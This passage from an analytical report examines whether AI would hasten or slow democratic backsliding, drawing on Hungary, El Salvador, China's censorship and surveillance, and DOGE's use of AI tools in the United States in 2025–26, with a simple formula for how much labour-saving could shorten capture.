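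Other authorities are stricter. The British information regulator, the ICO, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that freedom of information law applies to the prompts and outputs public bodies hold, and that staff must search the AI tool when a request covers them. King County, in Washington state, treats prompts and outputs as public records when they concern county business. CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) recounts how journalists at Cascade PBS used that state's law to get city officials' ChatGPT conversations. Software makes it easy to keep a full record of a government's orders, but a legislature has to require the government to keep that record and let others read it.

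### What legislatures, auditors and courts could do

Official checks have more to gain than private ones, because they can impose penalties or demand documents that a newspaper can't get. Schneier and Sanders note that legislators, especially in state and local government, have few staff and have long relied on lobbyists to help draft bills. An AI tool could do some of that work and also help with oversight. If a ministry delivered 40,000 pages the night before a hearing, a committee with three staff members could use the tool to find the passages that contradict the minister's earlier testimony.

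Auditors usually check a sample of payments because they can't read them all. With AI, an audit office could compare every contract with the company register and pick out rival bidders that share an address or a director. In its journal, the European Court of Auditors (2026) discusses the opportunities and difficulties of using AI in audits.

Secret programmes are harder to check. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that small teams using "paper-era methods" can't review systems that work at machine speed. The company has promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits, which is very little compared with what governments spend on the systems under review. It also plans to test tools that let authorised reviewers see the inputs and outputs behind an AI-assisted decision. This would partly answer Rozenshtein's worry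 about classified systems that nobody outside can inspect or explain. But only authorised officials would see the findings, and OpenAI has an interest in making national security uses of AI acceptable because it supplies AI for them.

Courts are the best example of a check that has sped up. Since at least 2019, Brazil's judiciary has used AI to distribute cases, find duplicates, transcribe hearings and prepare routine orders, while judges still make the decisions. In 2025 the supreme court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years. Schneier and Sanders credit AI for the gain in efficiency, though the backlog figure alone can't rule out other causes. Lawyers adopted the same tools, and new cases rose by nearly 40 percent in five years. Schneier and Sanders don't think this is necessarily bad, since suing the government is a form of civic participation.

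Brazil's experience weakens the assumption that AI would speed up the executive but not the courts. It doesn't show that courts can stop a president sooner, because AI can shorten the queue of cases, but both sides still need time to argue a contested case and appeal.

### Whether labour is what watchdogs lack

The first premise is the weakest. Critics say watchdogs mainly lack access to information, attention to their findings, and anyone willing to enforce the rules.

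*Openwashing by Architecture* (Peixoto, 2026) splits accountability into four steps: the government discloses information, the information reaches the public, citizens make sense of it, and the government responds. Peixoto had hoped that AI would remove the need for programmers and accountants in the middle steps. In a small test, he built an AI tool to query the budget data of a middle-income Latin American country he calls Apertura, and asked it about a single oversight institution. The tool quickly produced clean charts, but they showed about one-fifth of the institution's real budget.

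Peixoto found the true figure in parliamentary testimony, press reports and audit documents. The finance ministry had published fuller numbers, but in dashboards that software couldn't easily read. He concludes that AI speeds up the two middle steps, while governments never properly completed the first and have done even less about the last. Worse, a citizen who trusted the charts would have been confident in a wrong figure. This is one institution in one country, but AI should make this kind of task easy, and the labour-saving part worked as intended.

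By making scrutiny easier, AI can also use up the attention of the people who have to respond to it. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) notes that AI has made it easier to file information requests but has increased the burden on public authorities. The ICO says officials complain of long, repetitive requests that are hard to interpret. Its guidance allows authorities to consider refusing requests that impose an excessive burden, or that a group sends in bulk as part of a campaign. These rules are sensible if an agency is honest, but a hostile agency could use them as a lawful excuse to refuse an important request. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further, arguing that if any rich interest group can automate participation at no cost, participation has in effect been abolished.

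Enforcement is the hardest problem to fix with more labour. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to preserve their records, unconstitutional and advised that the president need not obey it. The department stated this in writing, so AI was not needed to discover it. Point of Order's *OLC’s Attack on the Presidential Records Act* (2026) notes that Congress held several hearings in response to a much smaller change by George W. Bush, and suggests that it no longer pushes back like this. A judge did push back, ruling in May that the White House must keep complying, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports.

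Even a court victory can come late. McMahon temporarily blocked grant cancellations in 2025, but her final ruling came 13 months after officials announced them. By then the administration had cut more than half of the NEH's staff and dismissed 22 of its 26 advisory board members, according to a summary in Ground News' *Elon Musk-Backed DOGE 'Blatantly Used' ChatGPT and DEI, LGBTQ Keywords*.

Supporters can reply that access and attention are also partly limited by labour. Peixoto himself argues that AI made Apertura's missing money easier to demonstrate, because anyone can now repeat the query and publish the gap. Officials can use AI to handle large numbers of public comments, as Fort Collins in Colorado did when it analysed more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a land-use dispute. Lawsuits take labour too, so more people can bring them when AI reduces the work of drafting.

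This argument answers the concern about attention well and the concern about access fairly well, although no tool can read a file that the government never releases. It answers the concern about enforcement only where the courts are independent. AI makes it easier to draft a case and bring it before a judge, but a parliamentary majority loyal to the government can still refuse to hold a hearing.

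### What the argument needs from the law and the press

The law has to require officials to keep their prompts and logs, give outsiders a right to see them, and let injured people sue before judges who can compel the government to produce evidence. It also has to protect sources. *Free Journalism* (Eyakuze, 2025), by the head of the Open Government Partnership, lists independent institutions, strong privacy protections and journalistic confidentiality as conditions for AI to help hold the powerful to account. A government can end that confidentiality by scanning its officials' messages, even if it closes no newspapers. The press also needs enough money and freedom to publish what it finds, and an audience that includes people who might change their vote.

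Leaders usually attack these conditions in an order that weakens the argument. Sato and colleagues found that courts and legislatures, the bodies that can force the government to disclose documents or reverse a decision, tend to weaken first. AI-assisted scrutiny is therefore most likely to slow capture in the first year or two, while judges still rule against the government. It would do less against a party that starts with enough seats to change the constitution, as Fidesz did.

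Once the courts and prosecutors have given in to the leader, journalists can still expose abuses, but any penalty has to wait for an election. Voters can still impose one, as Hungarians did when they removed Orbán in 2026. Scrutiny no longer delays the leader's next step, though it may help decide whether the government survives the next vote. The argument fails when the press can no longer reach enough voters to affect the result, or when the result can no longer remove the government.

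## The argument that AI would change the pace little

A third group of writers doubts that AI would make capture come much sooner or later. Some think that AI tools for controlling a population make errors no ruler can eliminate. Others think the pace depends on whether the leader's party votes together, judges resist, powerful allies stay loyal and the public approves. Either view could be right without the other, since even flawless surveillance would not give a leader the missing votes for a constitutional amendment.

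Most of these writers study China, Russia and Iran, where voters can't realistically remove the government. They mainly ask whether AI gives rulers complete control, and seldom whether rulers would gain that control sooner, so applying their findings to elected leaders takes some care.

### The calibration dilemma

An AI system that looks for threats gives each person a score, and the ruler has to decide how high the score must be before the police act on it. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people (false positives), who may turn against the government because of it, while raising it lets more opponents go unnoticed (false negatives).

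An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom are organising protests, and the government can run its system at either of two settings.

| Setting | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Flagged people who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 | just under 1% |
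| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 500 | 500 | about 1,000 | about 33% |

The loose setting does so badly because organisers are rare. There are 9,999 other adults for each organiser, so wrongly flagging 1 percent of them produces about 100 false positives per organiser. To catch 90 percent of the organisers and be right about at least half of the people it flagged, the government could wrongly flag no more than 900 people, or about one in 11,000 of the other adults.

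Anastasopoulos and Lian give a starker example, in which a system that is 99 percent accurate screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people. They say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, which is true for any given error rate. But a better system would have a lower error rate, and they accept that progress can shift the trade-off without eliminating it. How much the dilemma slows a ruler therefore depends on how low the error rate gets.

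Proponents of this view expect systems that predict protests to keep making large errors, partly because people adapt. Organisers who learn that the system tracks phones leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last year's protests relies on signs that this year's organisers avoid. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors reward stability and exaggerating threats when they are under orders to be vigilant. The companies that sell the software overstate its reliability.

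### What the end of zero-covid shows

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's retreat from its zero-covid policy in December 2022. The Health Code system gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or even leave home. Some people's codes turned red without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In Henan province, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest over a banking scandal. In November, protests against the lockdowns broke out across the country, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, in which a government tightens control, meets a backlash and abruptly loosens it.

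The case fits the dilemma only loosely. The Health Code was meant to detect infection, not dissent, and much of the anger was about lockdowns, which confined whole districts whatever the colour of residents' codes. The Henan depositors weren't false positives in the relevant sense either, because officials flagged them deliberately and they did mean to protest. The episode is better evidence that even a government with no election to lose may back down when its coercion affects too many people.

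It also took nearly three years. In Gultasli's interview *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, Anastasopoulos says that AI strengthens authoritarian control in the short run and that the calibration dilemma becomes decisive in the long run. That is a worry for a ruler who plans to stay for decades, but an elected leader may need the advantage only long enough to subdue the courts and rewrite the electoral law, which took Fidesz less than two years. If the backlash comes in the third year, the dilemma could make the leader's rule less stable without having delayed capture.

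### Rulers misled by their own repression

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI would distort dictators' decisions. Farrell (2023) restates the reasoning in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Officials whose careers depend on a statistic tend to doctor it, and software that learns from doctored statistics repeats the errors. The software can also reinforce its own errors. If it sends more police to one district, they record more offences there, and it then sends even more. Democracies have this problem too, but more people in them are free to point it out.

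An older, underlying difficulty is that a ruler wants to stop angry people from finding one another but also wants to know how angry they are. Silencing them keeps them apart but also hides their anger from the ruler, which is why some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether machine learning solves this problem. By Farrell's account, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity. Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves don't write the posts the model would need to learn from, so when a crisis makes them speak up, the model fails to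 recognise what they write.

Feeding the model more posts from censored sites barely helped. Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because people there said what Weibo users wouldn't. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, therefore warn that data from democracies is valuable to governments building repressive AI. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is more skeptical of this remedy in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. Law points out that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on Western sites, and says that studies of the technique found it didn't make up for the original bias. The two accounts are compatible, since imported data can help a good deal without fully correcting the bias.

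Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, because they are trained on a much wider range of text. But more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, as Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, so much of the Chinese text used to train any model comes from a censored internet. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Jennifer Pan says she doesn't know whether sorting through text will get cheaper for governments, because models can read more for them but also produce far more for them to read.

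Rulers can stay in power despite bad information. A reader commenting on Farrell's post objected that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion, relying on local officials and informants. That seems right, so the argument is better at explaining why rulers get nasty surprises than at showing that they lose control.

An elected leader also faces this problem late, because the data gets worse as repression succeeds. A government that has only begun to attack democratic checks still has opinion polls that people answer honestly, a critical press and citizens who complain under their own names, so its software can learn from good data. Yang's finding gives little reason to expect the erosion to start slowly, though a leader who has frightened everyone into silence may badly misjudge the next election.

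### What changes if the government still faces elections

AI surveillance can frighten people even when it doesn't work, because those who believe that the cameras recognise everybody may stay at home. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept this and call it the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. Sania and colleagues also link AI surveillance to self-censorship and lower political engagement. The bluff can fail, because people become less willing to defer to a system when they see it make obvious mistakes, but a leader who moves quickly may not need it to last.

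Under a secret ballot, the bluff can change what people do in public but not how they vote. Donors, candidates and officials with something to leak all have to do something that might be traced, so fear can weaken an opposition well before the vote. Ordinary voters can praise the government all year and then vote against it. The economist Timur Kuran calls such public pretence preference falsification, and it can fool a government into thinking it is safe. The government would have to make people doubt that their votes are secret before fear could change how they vote.

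Another answer is that innocent people's anger doesn't matter if they can't punish the government. Events in Iran support this. In January 2026, millions protested across all 31 provinces, despite street cameras that used AI to detect women breaking the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

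An elected government that can still lose office doesn't have that protection. In the invented country, the loose setting wrongly flags 1 percent of adults. If each of them turns against the government and persuades two relatives to do the same, the government loses 3 percent of the electorate, enough to decide a close election. The real loss could be much smaller if most of the people flagged already opposed the government, or belonged to a minority that its supporters dislike. A party that has tilted the electoral rules can also lose more votes and still win, as Fidesz did in 2014. Innocent people therefore gradually lose their power to punish the government as capture gets closer. That makes a captured state harder to free, but it doesn't help a leader get through the early stages of capture.

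The most serious objection to the calibration dilemma is that a government can check the people it flags before acting against them. Suppose a newer model reviews everyone flagged by the loose setting, clears 99 percent of the innocent people and keeps 90 percent of the organisers. The government is left with 810 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people, whereas the strict setting flagged the same number of innocent people but found only 500 organisers. These rates are also invented, but having software read 100,000 files is no longer expensive.

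The second check helps this much only if it uses information the first one lacked. Both models may flag a choir leader who messages 200 people every Thursday as an organiser if they use the same phone records. Law says human reviewers in China still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases, and that it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced the overall cost of public security. A Taiwanese estimate put that cost at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than China's official military budget, though a figure from that year can't show what newer models have saved.

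This answer holds for governments that face elections, and they have the most to gain from it because false positives lose them votes. They can also choose milder responses. If a flag leads to an arrest, the neighbors know about it. If it leads only to closer monitoring, or to a tax inspection that could have been routine, the person may never find out software was involved. Much of the backlash that Anastasopoulos and Lian expect depends on people knowing what the government has done to them.

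An elected leader may not need to search the whole population. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that AI is far more reliable at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects than at picking unknown suspects out of millions. The judges, editors and election officials who can block a leader are named on public websites. Even a search for leakers is easier in a small group. In a ministry of 5,000 people with ten leakers, the loose setting would flag nine leakers and about 50 innocent colleagues, few enough for one investigator to interview in a month. The dilemma is a serious obstacle to predicting protest, but a much smaller one to taking over a court or a ministry.

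### Politics as the limit on speed

Farrell writes that none of the new technologies "make politics go away". The best evidence for this view is the pace of backsliding before AI. Declines of similar size took roughly twice as long in India and Türkiye as in Hungary. These governments had access to much the same technology, so something else must explain the difference.

Seats in the legislature are the obvious candidate for what limits the pace. In El Salvador, Bukele took office in June 2019 but had to wait almost two years for a legislature that his allies controlled. On its first day, 1 May 2021, the new legislature dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber. The vote took only an evening, so most of the time had gone into winning the seats. Seats help a leader only if the party's legislators vote as the leader wants, and they have less reason to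 do so if they expect the leader to lose.

Carrier and Carothers also say that legislative majorities, established parties and leaders' political skills influence which institutions a leader attacks. They treat pace as a separate difference between countries and don't say that a majority determines it. The claim that politics determines the pace is therefore an inference from a handful of well-known cases, and nobody has tested it against a full set of countries.

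A leader's need to keep elites loyal can block a monitoring tool that works. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky (2026) recounts in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. If officials can defeat a monitoring system in a one-party state, a prime minister who needs regional party bosses to deliver votes may struggle to impose one. But the Chinese system threatened officials' illicit income, and they might have fought less hard against software that looked only for disloyalty to the leader.

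Rulers also need people to act on what the software finds. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that "seeing is not enforcing", since the people who carry out coercion can shirk, defect or disobey.

Public support for a leader affects all the other checks on that leader's power. Legislators stay loyal to a leader who wins elections, and judges find it harder to resist one whom most people admire. A government can hide complaints without resolving them. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (2026) that unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water still anger people in China after censors delete the posts about them. They add that heavy surveillance may reduce trust in the government.

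However, the comparison between countries doesn't show whether AI would change the overall pace. If ten people race on foot, fitness will explain most of the differences between their times, but those times don't show how fast they would go on bicycles. Similarly, political conditions could account for nearly all the variation between Hungary, Serbia and India, and AI could still help every future leader erode democratic checks faster. The American decline since 2025 doesn't resolve the question, because the president had both AI and a compliant Congress.

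AI might also change the political conditions, as writers who expect faster capture argue. The political scientist Molly Roberts tells Truex that AI could make governments less reliant on human agents, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expresses the same worry in an essay that Truex quotes. If they are right, AI could supply some of the loyalty a leader needs, and the leader wouldn't have to wait for it. It is much harder to see how AI could give a leader a two-thirds majority, except by winning over voters.

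Carrozza and colleagues agree that AI hasn't given established autocracies total control, but they think it helps governments more than it constrains them in countries that are still becoming autocratic. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local police and informants before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy facial recognition and "safe city" systems ready-made, and Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia have all shown interest in such tools. Their interest doesn't show that the tools work, and Carrozza and colleagues don't measure how much time any government has saved. But if they are right, the disappointing results from China are a poor guide to what the same tools would do for a newly elected leader elsewhere.

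## Which steps of capture AI could shorten

How much AI could speed up capture depends on what delays each step. A president can dismiss an official in a minute but may have to wait years for a seat on the constitutional court to fall vacant. Some steps take hours of labour, such as reading, drafting and checking. Others need somebody else's consent, in the form of a vote or a ruling, or can't happen until a certain date.

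### Labour, consent and the calendar

| Main limit | Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | Drafting laws, decrees and regulations | Most of the drafting | Debate, public comment and the vote |
| Labour | Vetting officials for loyalty | Reading their files and posts | Finding replacements who will take the job |
| Labour | Building tax or criminal cases against opponents | Searching records for violations | The trial and any appeal |
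| Labour | Choosing grants and contracts to cancel | Reading and sorting them | Lawsuits over the cancellations |
| Consent | Passing a law or amending the constitution | Very little | Winning enough votes in parliament |
| Consent | Getting courts to uphold the changes | Writing the government's briefs | The judges' ruling |
| Calendar | Gaining a larger majority | Some campaign work | The wait for election day |
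| Calendar | Replacing judges who serve fixed terms | Nothing | The wait for vacancies |

Most steps have more than one limit, so the table lists each under its main one. A leader can also change what limits a step. A government with enough votes can lower the retirement age for judges, which replaces a ten-year wait with a single vote. Once Bukele's allies in El Salvador had enough seats in the legislature, they needed only one vote to remove the constitutional judges. A leader who doesn't have the votes can do something similar with emergency powers.

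Getting officials to carry out orders is the hardest step to classify. It currently requires their consent, but if software could do their jobs, as Forethought fears, this step would become ordinary labour, and AI could then speed up much more of the process.

### How much time faster labour would save

A simple formula gives the time that capture would take with AI:

**T' = T[(1 − f) + f/s]**

T is the time capture takes without AI, f is the share of that time limited by labour, and s is how many times faster AI makes the labour. Programmers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

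Suppose capture would take 48 months without AI, and AI makes the labour ten times faster. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) promised a gain of about this size. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes a presentation in which DOGE told the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that an AI tool would cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent.

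If labour accounts for half of the 48 months, capture takes 48 × (0.5 + 0.05), or about 26 months. If labour accounts for 90 percent, it takes about 9. Finishing in 6 months requires a labour share of about 97 percent. Even if AI did all the labour instantly, the share would still have to be 87.5 percent. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the labour share, f, for any country, but they show that going from "years to months" assumes a high one.

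Better AI may speed up capture less than one would expect. If the labour share, f, is one half, going from a tenfold to a thousandfold speed-up saves just over two more months, because the other 24 months are spent waiting for votes, rulings and elections. People who disagree about the pace of capture therefore disagree mostly about f, even when they seem to be arguing about how capable AI will become.

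The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but in practice many overlap. If a government spends 20 months vetting officials while it waits 24 months for an election, cutting the vetting to 2 months doesn't bring capture any closer. A government with a small staff, however, may have to attack the courts before the broadcasters because the same lawyers handle both. If AI let those lawyers do both at once, it could save more time than the formula predicts.

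### The race with the checks

Capture also has to finish before anyone stops it. To stop it, the people who check a government must find out what it is doing (detection), get a court or legislature to rule against it (judgment), and make it comply (enforcement). If these steps take D, J and E months, capture succeeds only if T' is less than D + J + E.

AI can shorten detection when outsiders can read the records. It can also shorten the paperwork in judgment, but it does little to speed up hearings, appeals or enforcement. The side that spends more of its time on labour gains more from AI.

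Small differences can decide the race. Suppose the checks would need 30 months without AI, and the leader needs 26.4 months with it. If a fifth of the checks' time is labour and AI also speeds that up tenfold, they need 24.6 months and stop the leader. If only a tenth is labour, they need 27.3 months and are too late. These numbers are invented too, but the example suggests that estimating only the government's side of the race isn't enough to tell who wins.

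A real country has many such races at once, one for each purge or decree, and a judge can pause a measure long before the final ruling. A late ruling can still help, though a cancelled grant is easier to restore than an office whose staff have found other jobs.

### What Trump did without AI

The United States since January 2025 is the best test so far of what determines how fast democratic checks erode. Its democracy declined unusually fast by V-Dem's measure, and the government used AI tools during that period.

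The most important steps needed hardly any labour. The Steady State's *Accelerating Authoritarian Dynamics*, an assessment by former US intelligence officers, reports that Trump dismissed the inspectors general of 17 agencies in his first days back in office without giving Congress the notice the law requires. The inspector general of the US Agency for International Development lost his job the day after his office criticised its dismantling. Trump was on course to issue about 275 executive orders in 2025, more than five times his first-term rate, although his party controlled both chambers of Congress and could have passed laws instead.

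Carrier and Carothers add that in February 2025 President Trump fired the heads of the office that protects federal whistleblowers and the office that oversees ethics rules. The administration had already paused federal financial assistance that Congress had approved. By August the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, had found three violations of the law against withholding such money. The Republican majorities in Congress mostly did not challenge these actions.

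Aides may have used AI to draft some of the orders, but earlier presidents had plenty of people who could draft an order, and a dismissal takes one letter. Those presidents held back because they expected Congress, the courts or their own party to object. In 2025 Congress didn't object, which fits the view that politics determines how fast democratic checks erode.

Much of the speed also came from skipping steps, which the formula doesn't cover. Software can't shorten the 30 days' notice required for Congress, but a president can avoid the wait by ignoring the requirement. However, skipping a step gives his opponents grounds to sue.

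### What DOGE did with AI

DOGE used AI for the kind of work the table lists under labour, and the work went quickly. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the engineer Sahil Lavingia built a tool to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He started on 17 March 2025 and had a first version the next day. An executive order had given agencies 30 days for the review, and Lavingia said nobody could read 90,000 contracts by hand in that time.

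The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. It read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract, using models that were already outdated. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes but said that VA staff later corrected them and that staff reviewed all the contracts before any were cancelled.

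The tool's effect on the cancellations is hard to establish. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list. DOGE had also been picking contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived. One employee remembered having a few hours to defend a contract, which would speed up cancellations without any AI, and an email from that period limited the defence to 255 characters.

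DOGE planned to use an AI tool to go through about 200,000 federal regulations and aimed to eliminate half of them by January 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted in beSpacific's *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reports that the tool made decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections at HUD in under two weeks, though one employee said it made several errors.

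The HUD presentation that FedScoop describes also estimated that AI could analyse more than 100,000 public comments in 2.4 hours, compared with 36 hours for staff. A former Labor Department official called the 36-hour figure wildly wrong, because such reviews often took weeks. If so, the tool would save even more time than HUD estimated, provided it does the same job as the people it replaces. It's also unclear whether HUD has rescinded any rule on the tool's advice. Even if AI shortens the work of deciding which rules to repeal, an agency must normally still publish a proposal, take comments and survive a lawsuit.

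The cancelled humanities grants are the clearest example of what AI contributed. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, recounts that two DOGE officials first met the leaders of the National Endowment for the Humanities on 12 March 2025 and sent most of the termination letters on 2 April. Before that meeting, one of the officials, Justin Fox, had searched the grants for words such as "gay" and "equality" and listed some as "Craziest Grants". The agency's staff had also rated the grants by hand.

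ChatGPT then classified 1,162 short descriptions. A person spending two minutes on each could have done this in about 39 hours, so AI saved roughly one working week. ChatGPT also made bad mistakes, such as labelling a history of the plastics industry's influence on city governments as diversity, equity and inclusion. A person in a hurry might have made fewer such mistakes, but Fox wasn't checking for them.

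DOGE saved far more time by skipping the agency's usual review and overruling its head. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, asked Fox to spare projects that the spreadsheet showed had nothing to do with diversity. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused and sent the letters under McDonald's name. To get around the need for McDonald's consent, Fox had told him they were under "pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was untrue and just a tactic to hurry him. McDonald didn't know that they had used AI.

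These tools were crude by the standards of late 2026, and current models would probably misread far fewer contracts. That would raise s but would not affect the lawsuits that followed.

### How quickly the courts responded

Detection took almost no time for most of what the administration did in 2025, because it announced its orders and the people it dismissed knew at once. Charalambous (2025), in *220 lawsuits in 100 days*, counted more than two lawsuits a day. Over about the same period, at least 123 rulings blocked the administration at least temporarily, according to a New York Times count cited in All Rise News' *Trump's First 100 Days*. By July there had been at least 500 lawsuits, and The Washington Times (2025) found that judges had ruled against the president 75 percent of the time.

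Judges' strongest tool was the nationwide injunction, which blocks a policy everywhere and not just for the people who sued. In Trump's second term, they issued about 35 before the Supreme Court intervened, according to The Guardian's *How the courts became the biggest roadblock to Trump's plans* (2025). They issued 64 in his entire first term, according to a Harvard Law Review count that the Congressional Research Service reports. The two counts may use different definitions, but judges were clearly issuing these injunctions faster than before, and the volume of lawsuits explains this well enough without AI.

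*Legal affairs of the second Trump presidency* records that on 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that district courts could not issue such injunctions. Higher courts also undid many narrower rulings. Chad Mizelle, a former senior Justice Department official, wrote on X that appeals had paused or overturned 133 rulings against the administration in 2025, a count that Fox News repeats. A pause often means only that the policy may continue while the case goes on, so the count does not prove Mizelle's claim that the district judges were wrong. But a pause does help a government that wants to act before the courts reach a final decision.

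Final judgments took much longer. At one point Lawfare's *Trump Administration Litigation Tracker* listed 371 active cases, but only 16 in which a judge had ruled against the government by summary judgment or permanent injunction and 24 that the government had won outright.

The first lawsuit in the humanities case came on 1 May 2025, four weeks after the letters. McMahon's temporary block later that year also stopped the government from spending the money on anything else. She dismissed the claims about staff cuts and closed programmes, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so the court never ruled on the dismantling of the agency itself.

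The use of ChatGPT took longer to become public. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and said they were the complete record. In December 2025 McMahon held that they were not, and the government then handed over about 3,700 more, which revealed the method. AI could have read all of them in an afternoon, but the plaintiffs had spent months getting them. At the VA, reporters learned how the contract tool worked after a source gave them the code. GIJN notes that the department had not disclosed AI's prominent role.

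Enforcement was the weakest part. By July 2025, plaintiffs or judges had accused the administration of defying the courts in a third of the more than 160 lawsuits with a substantive ruling, according to a count Carrier and Carothers cite. In August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against the mass freeze on climate and infrastructure grants, more than a year after it began. Even then, the court said it could not force the agencies to pay, Guillén (2026) reports in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

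In 2025, labour was seldom the main source of delay for either the president or the checks on his power. Lawyers filed quickly and judges issued temporary rulings quickly. The delays came from appeals, disputes over documents and waiting for the government to comply.

### What the midterms changed

Elections still took place on schedule. On 3 November 2026, about 21 months after Trump's inauguration, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and they take control in January. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats. Voters were angry about high prices, the war in Iran and corruption, according to *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (PBS News, 2026).

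Although the president had weakened many checks, the result shows that he had not reached capture, since voters could still take the legislature away from his party. To avoid the effects of the midterms entirely, he would have had to finish within about 23 and a half months, before the new Congress met. By the formula, a leader who needs 48 months without AI could meet that deadline with a tenfold speed-up in labour only if labour accounts for at least about 57 percent of the time. Nothing in the American record suggests a share that high, though the share may differ in other countries.

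The legislature's check on the executive will become much stronger in January, when Democrats take the majority. In 2025 Democratic lawmakers and an independent senator repeatedly asked the Department of Veterans Affairs for a full list of cancelled contracts, but ProPublica reports that the lists they received were incomplete and inaccurate. Democratic committee staff eventually counted 655 cancellations themselves. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) explains that the new majority will be able to subpoena such records and compel officials to testify. The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's judicial nominees.

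Congress's power to penalise the president is much smaller. He can veto bills and pardon officials for federal crimes. Stanton (2026), in *Democrats eye sweeping probes of Trump and his allies*, expects Democrats to hold 260 House seats, enough to impeach him, but only 56 in the Senate, so they would need at least 11 Republicans to reach the two-thirds required to remove him. If an official defies a subpoena, Congress can hold that person in contempt, but the president's own Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The conservative lawyer Jonathan Turley told Stanton that two years was little time to settle the disputes over executive privilege, the president's claimed right to withhold information.

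## What each side assumes about the capacity of the state

The time AI could save a leader depends partly on the capacity of the state that leader takes over. A president can have software read tax returns overnight if the tax office keeps them in one database, but not if they are on paper in provincial offices, whatever models are available. The strength of the checks on a leader also depends partly on the state's capacity, because a ruling against the government achieves little unless someone carries it out.

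### Three kinds of capacity

The argument about AI involves three kinds of state capacity that don't always go together. The first is the ability to monitor and coerce people, for instance by finding one organiser in a crowd and arresting her. The second is the ability to administer, which covers collecting taxes, paying pensions and issuing permits. The third is the ability to enforce limits on the government itself, so that a ministry repays money an auditor says it misspent or reinstates an official it wrongly dismissed.

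The sociologist Michael Mann drew a related distinction in *The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984). Despotic power is what rulers can do without routinely negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A medieval king might have had a courtier beheaded on a whim, but he couldn't have deducted income tax from every wage in the kingdom, so he had more despotic power and less infrastructural power than a Danish prime minister has today.

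Monitoring and administration are both forms of infrastructural power. Backsliding, in Mann's terms, is a rise in despotic power, often in a state whose infrastructural power hardly changes. Enforcing limits on the government is harder to classify, because it keeps despotic power low but also requires infrastructure, such as auditors, archives and people to serve court orders. Many of those people work for the executive. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department.

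AI could add to both kinds of power at once. Software that reads every tax return gives the state more infrastructural power. If the president also no longer has to persuade the tax office's staff to use those returns against opponents, despotic power rises as well. (Mann had groups outside the state in mind, so this stretches his term a little.)

### Whether each set of assumptions holds together

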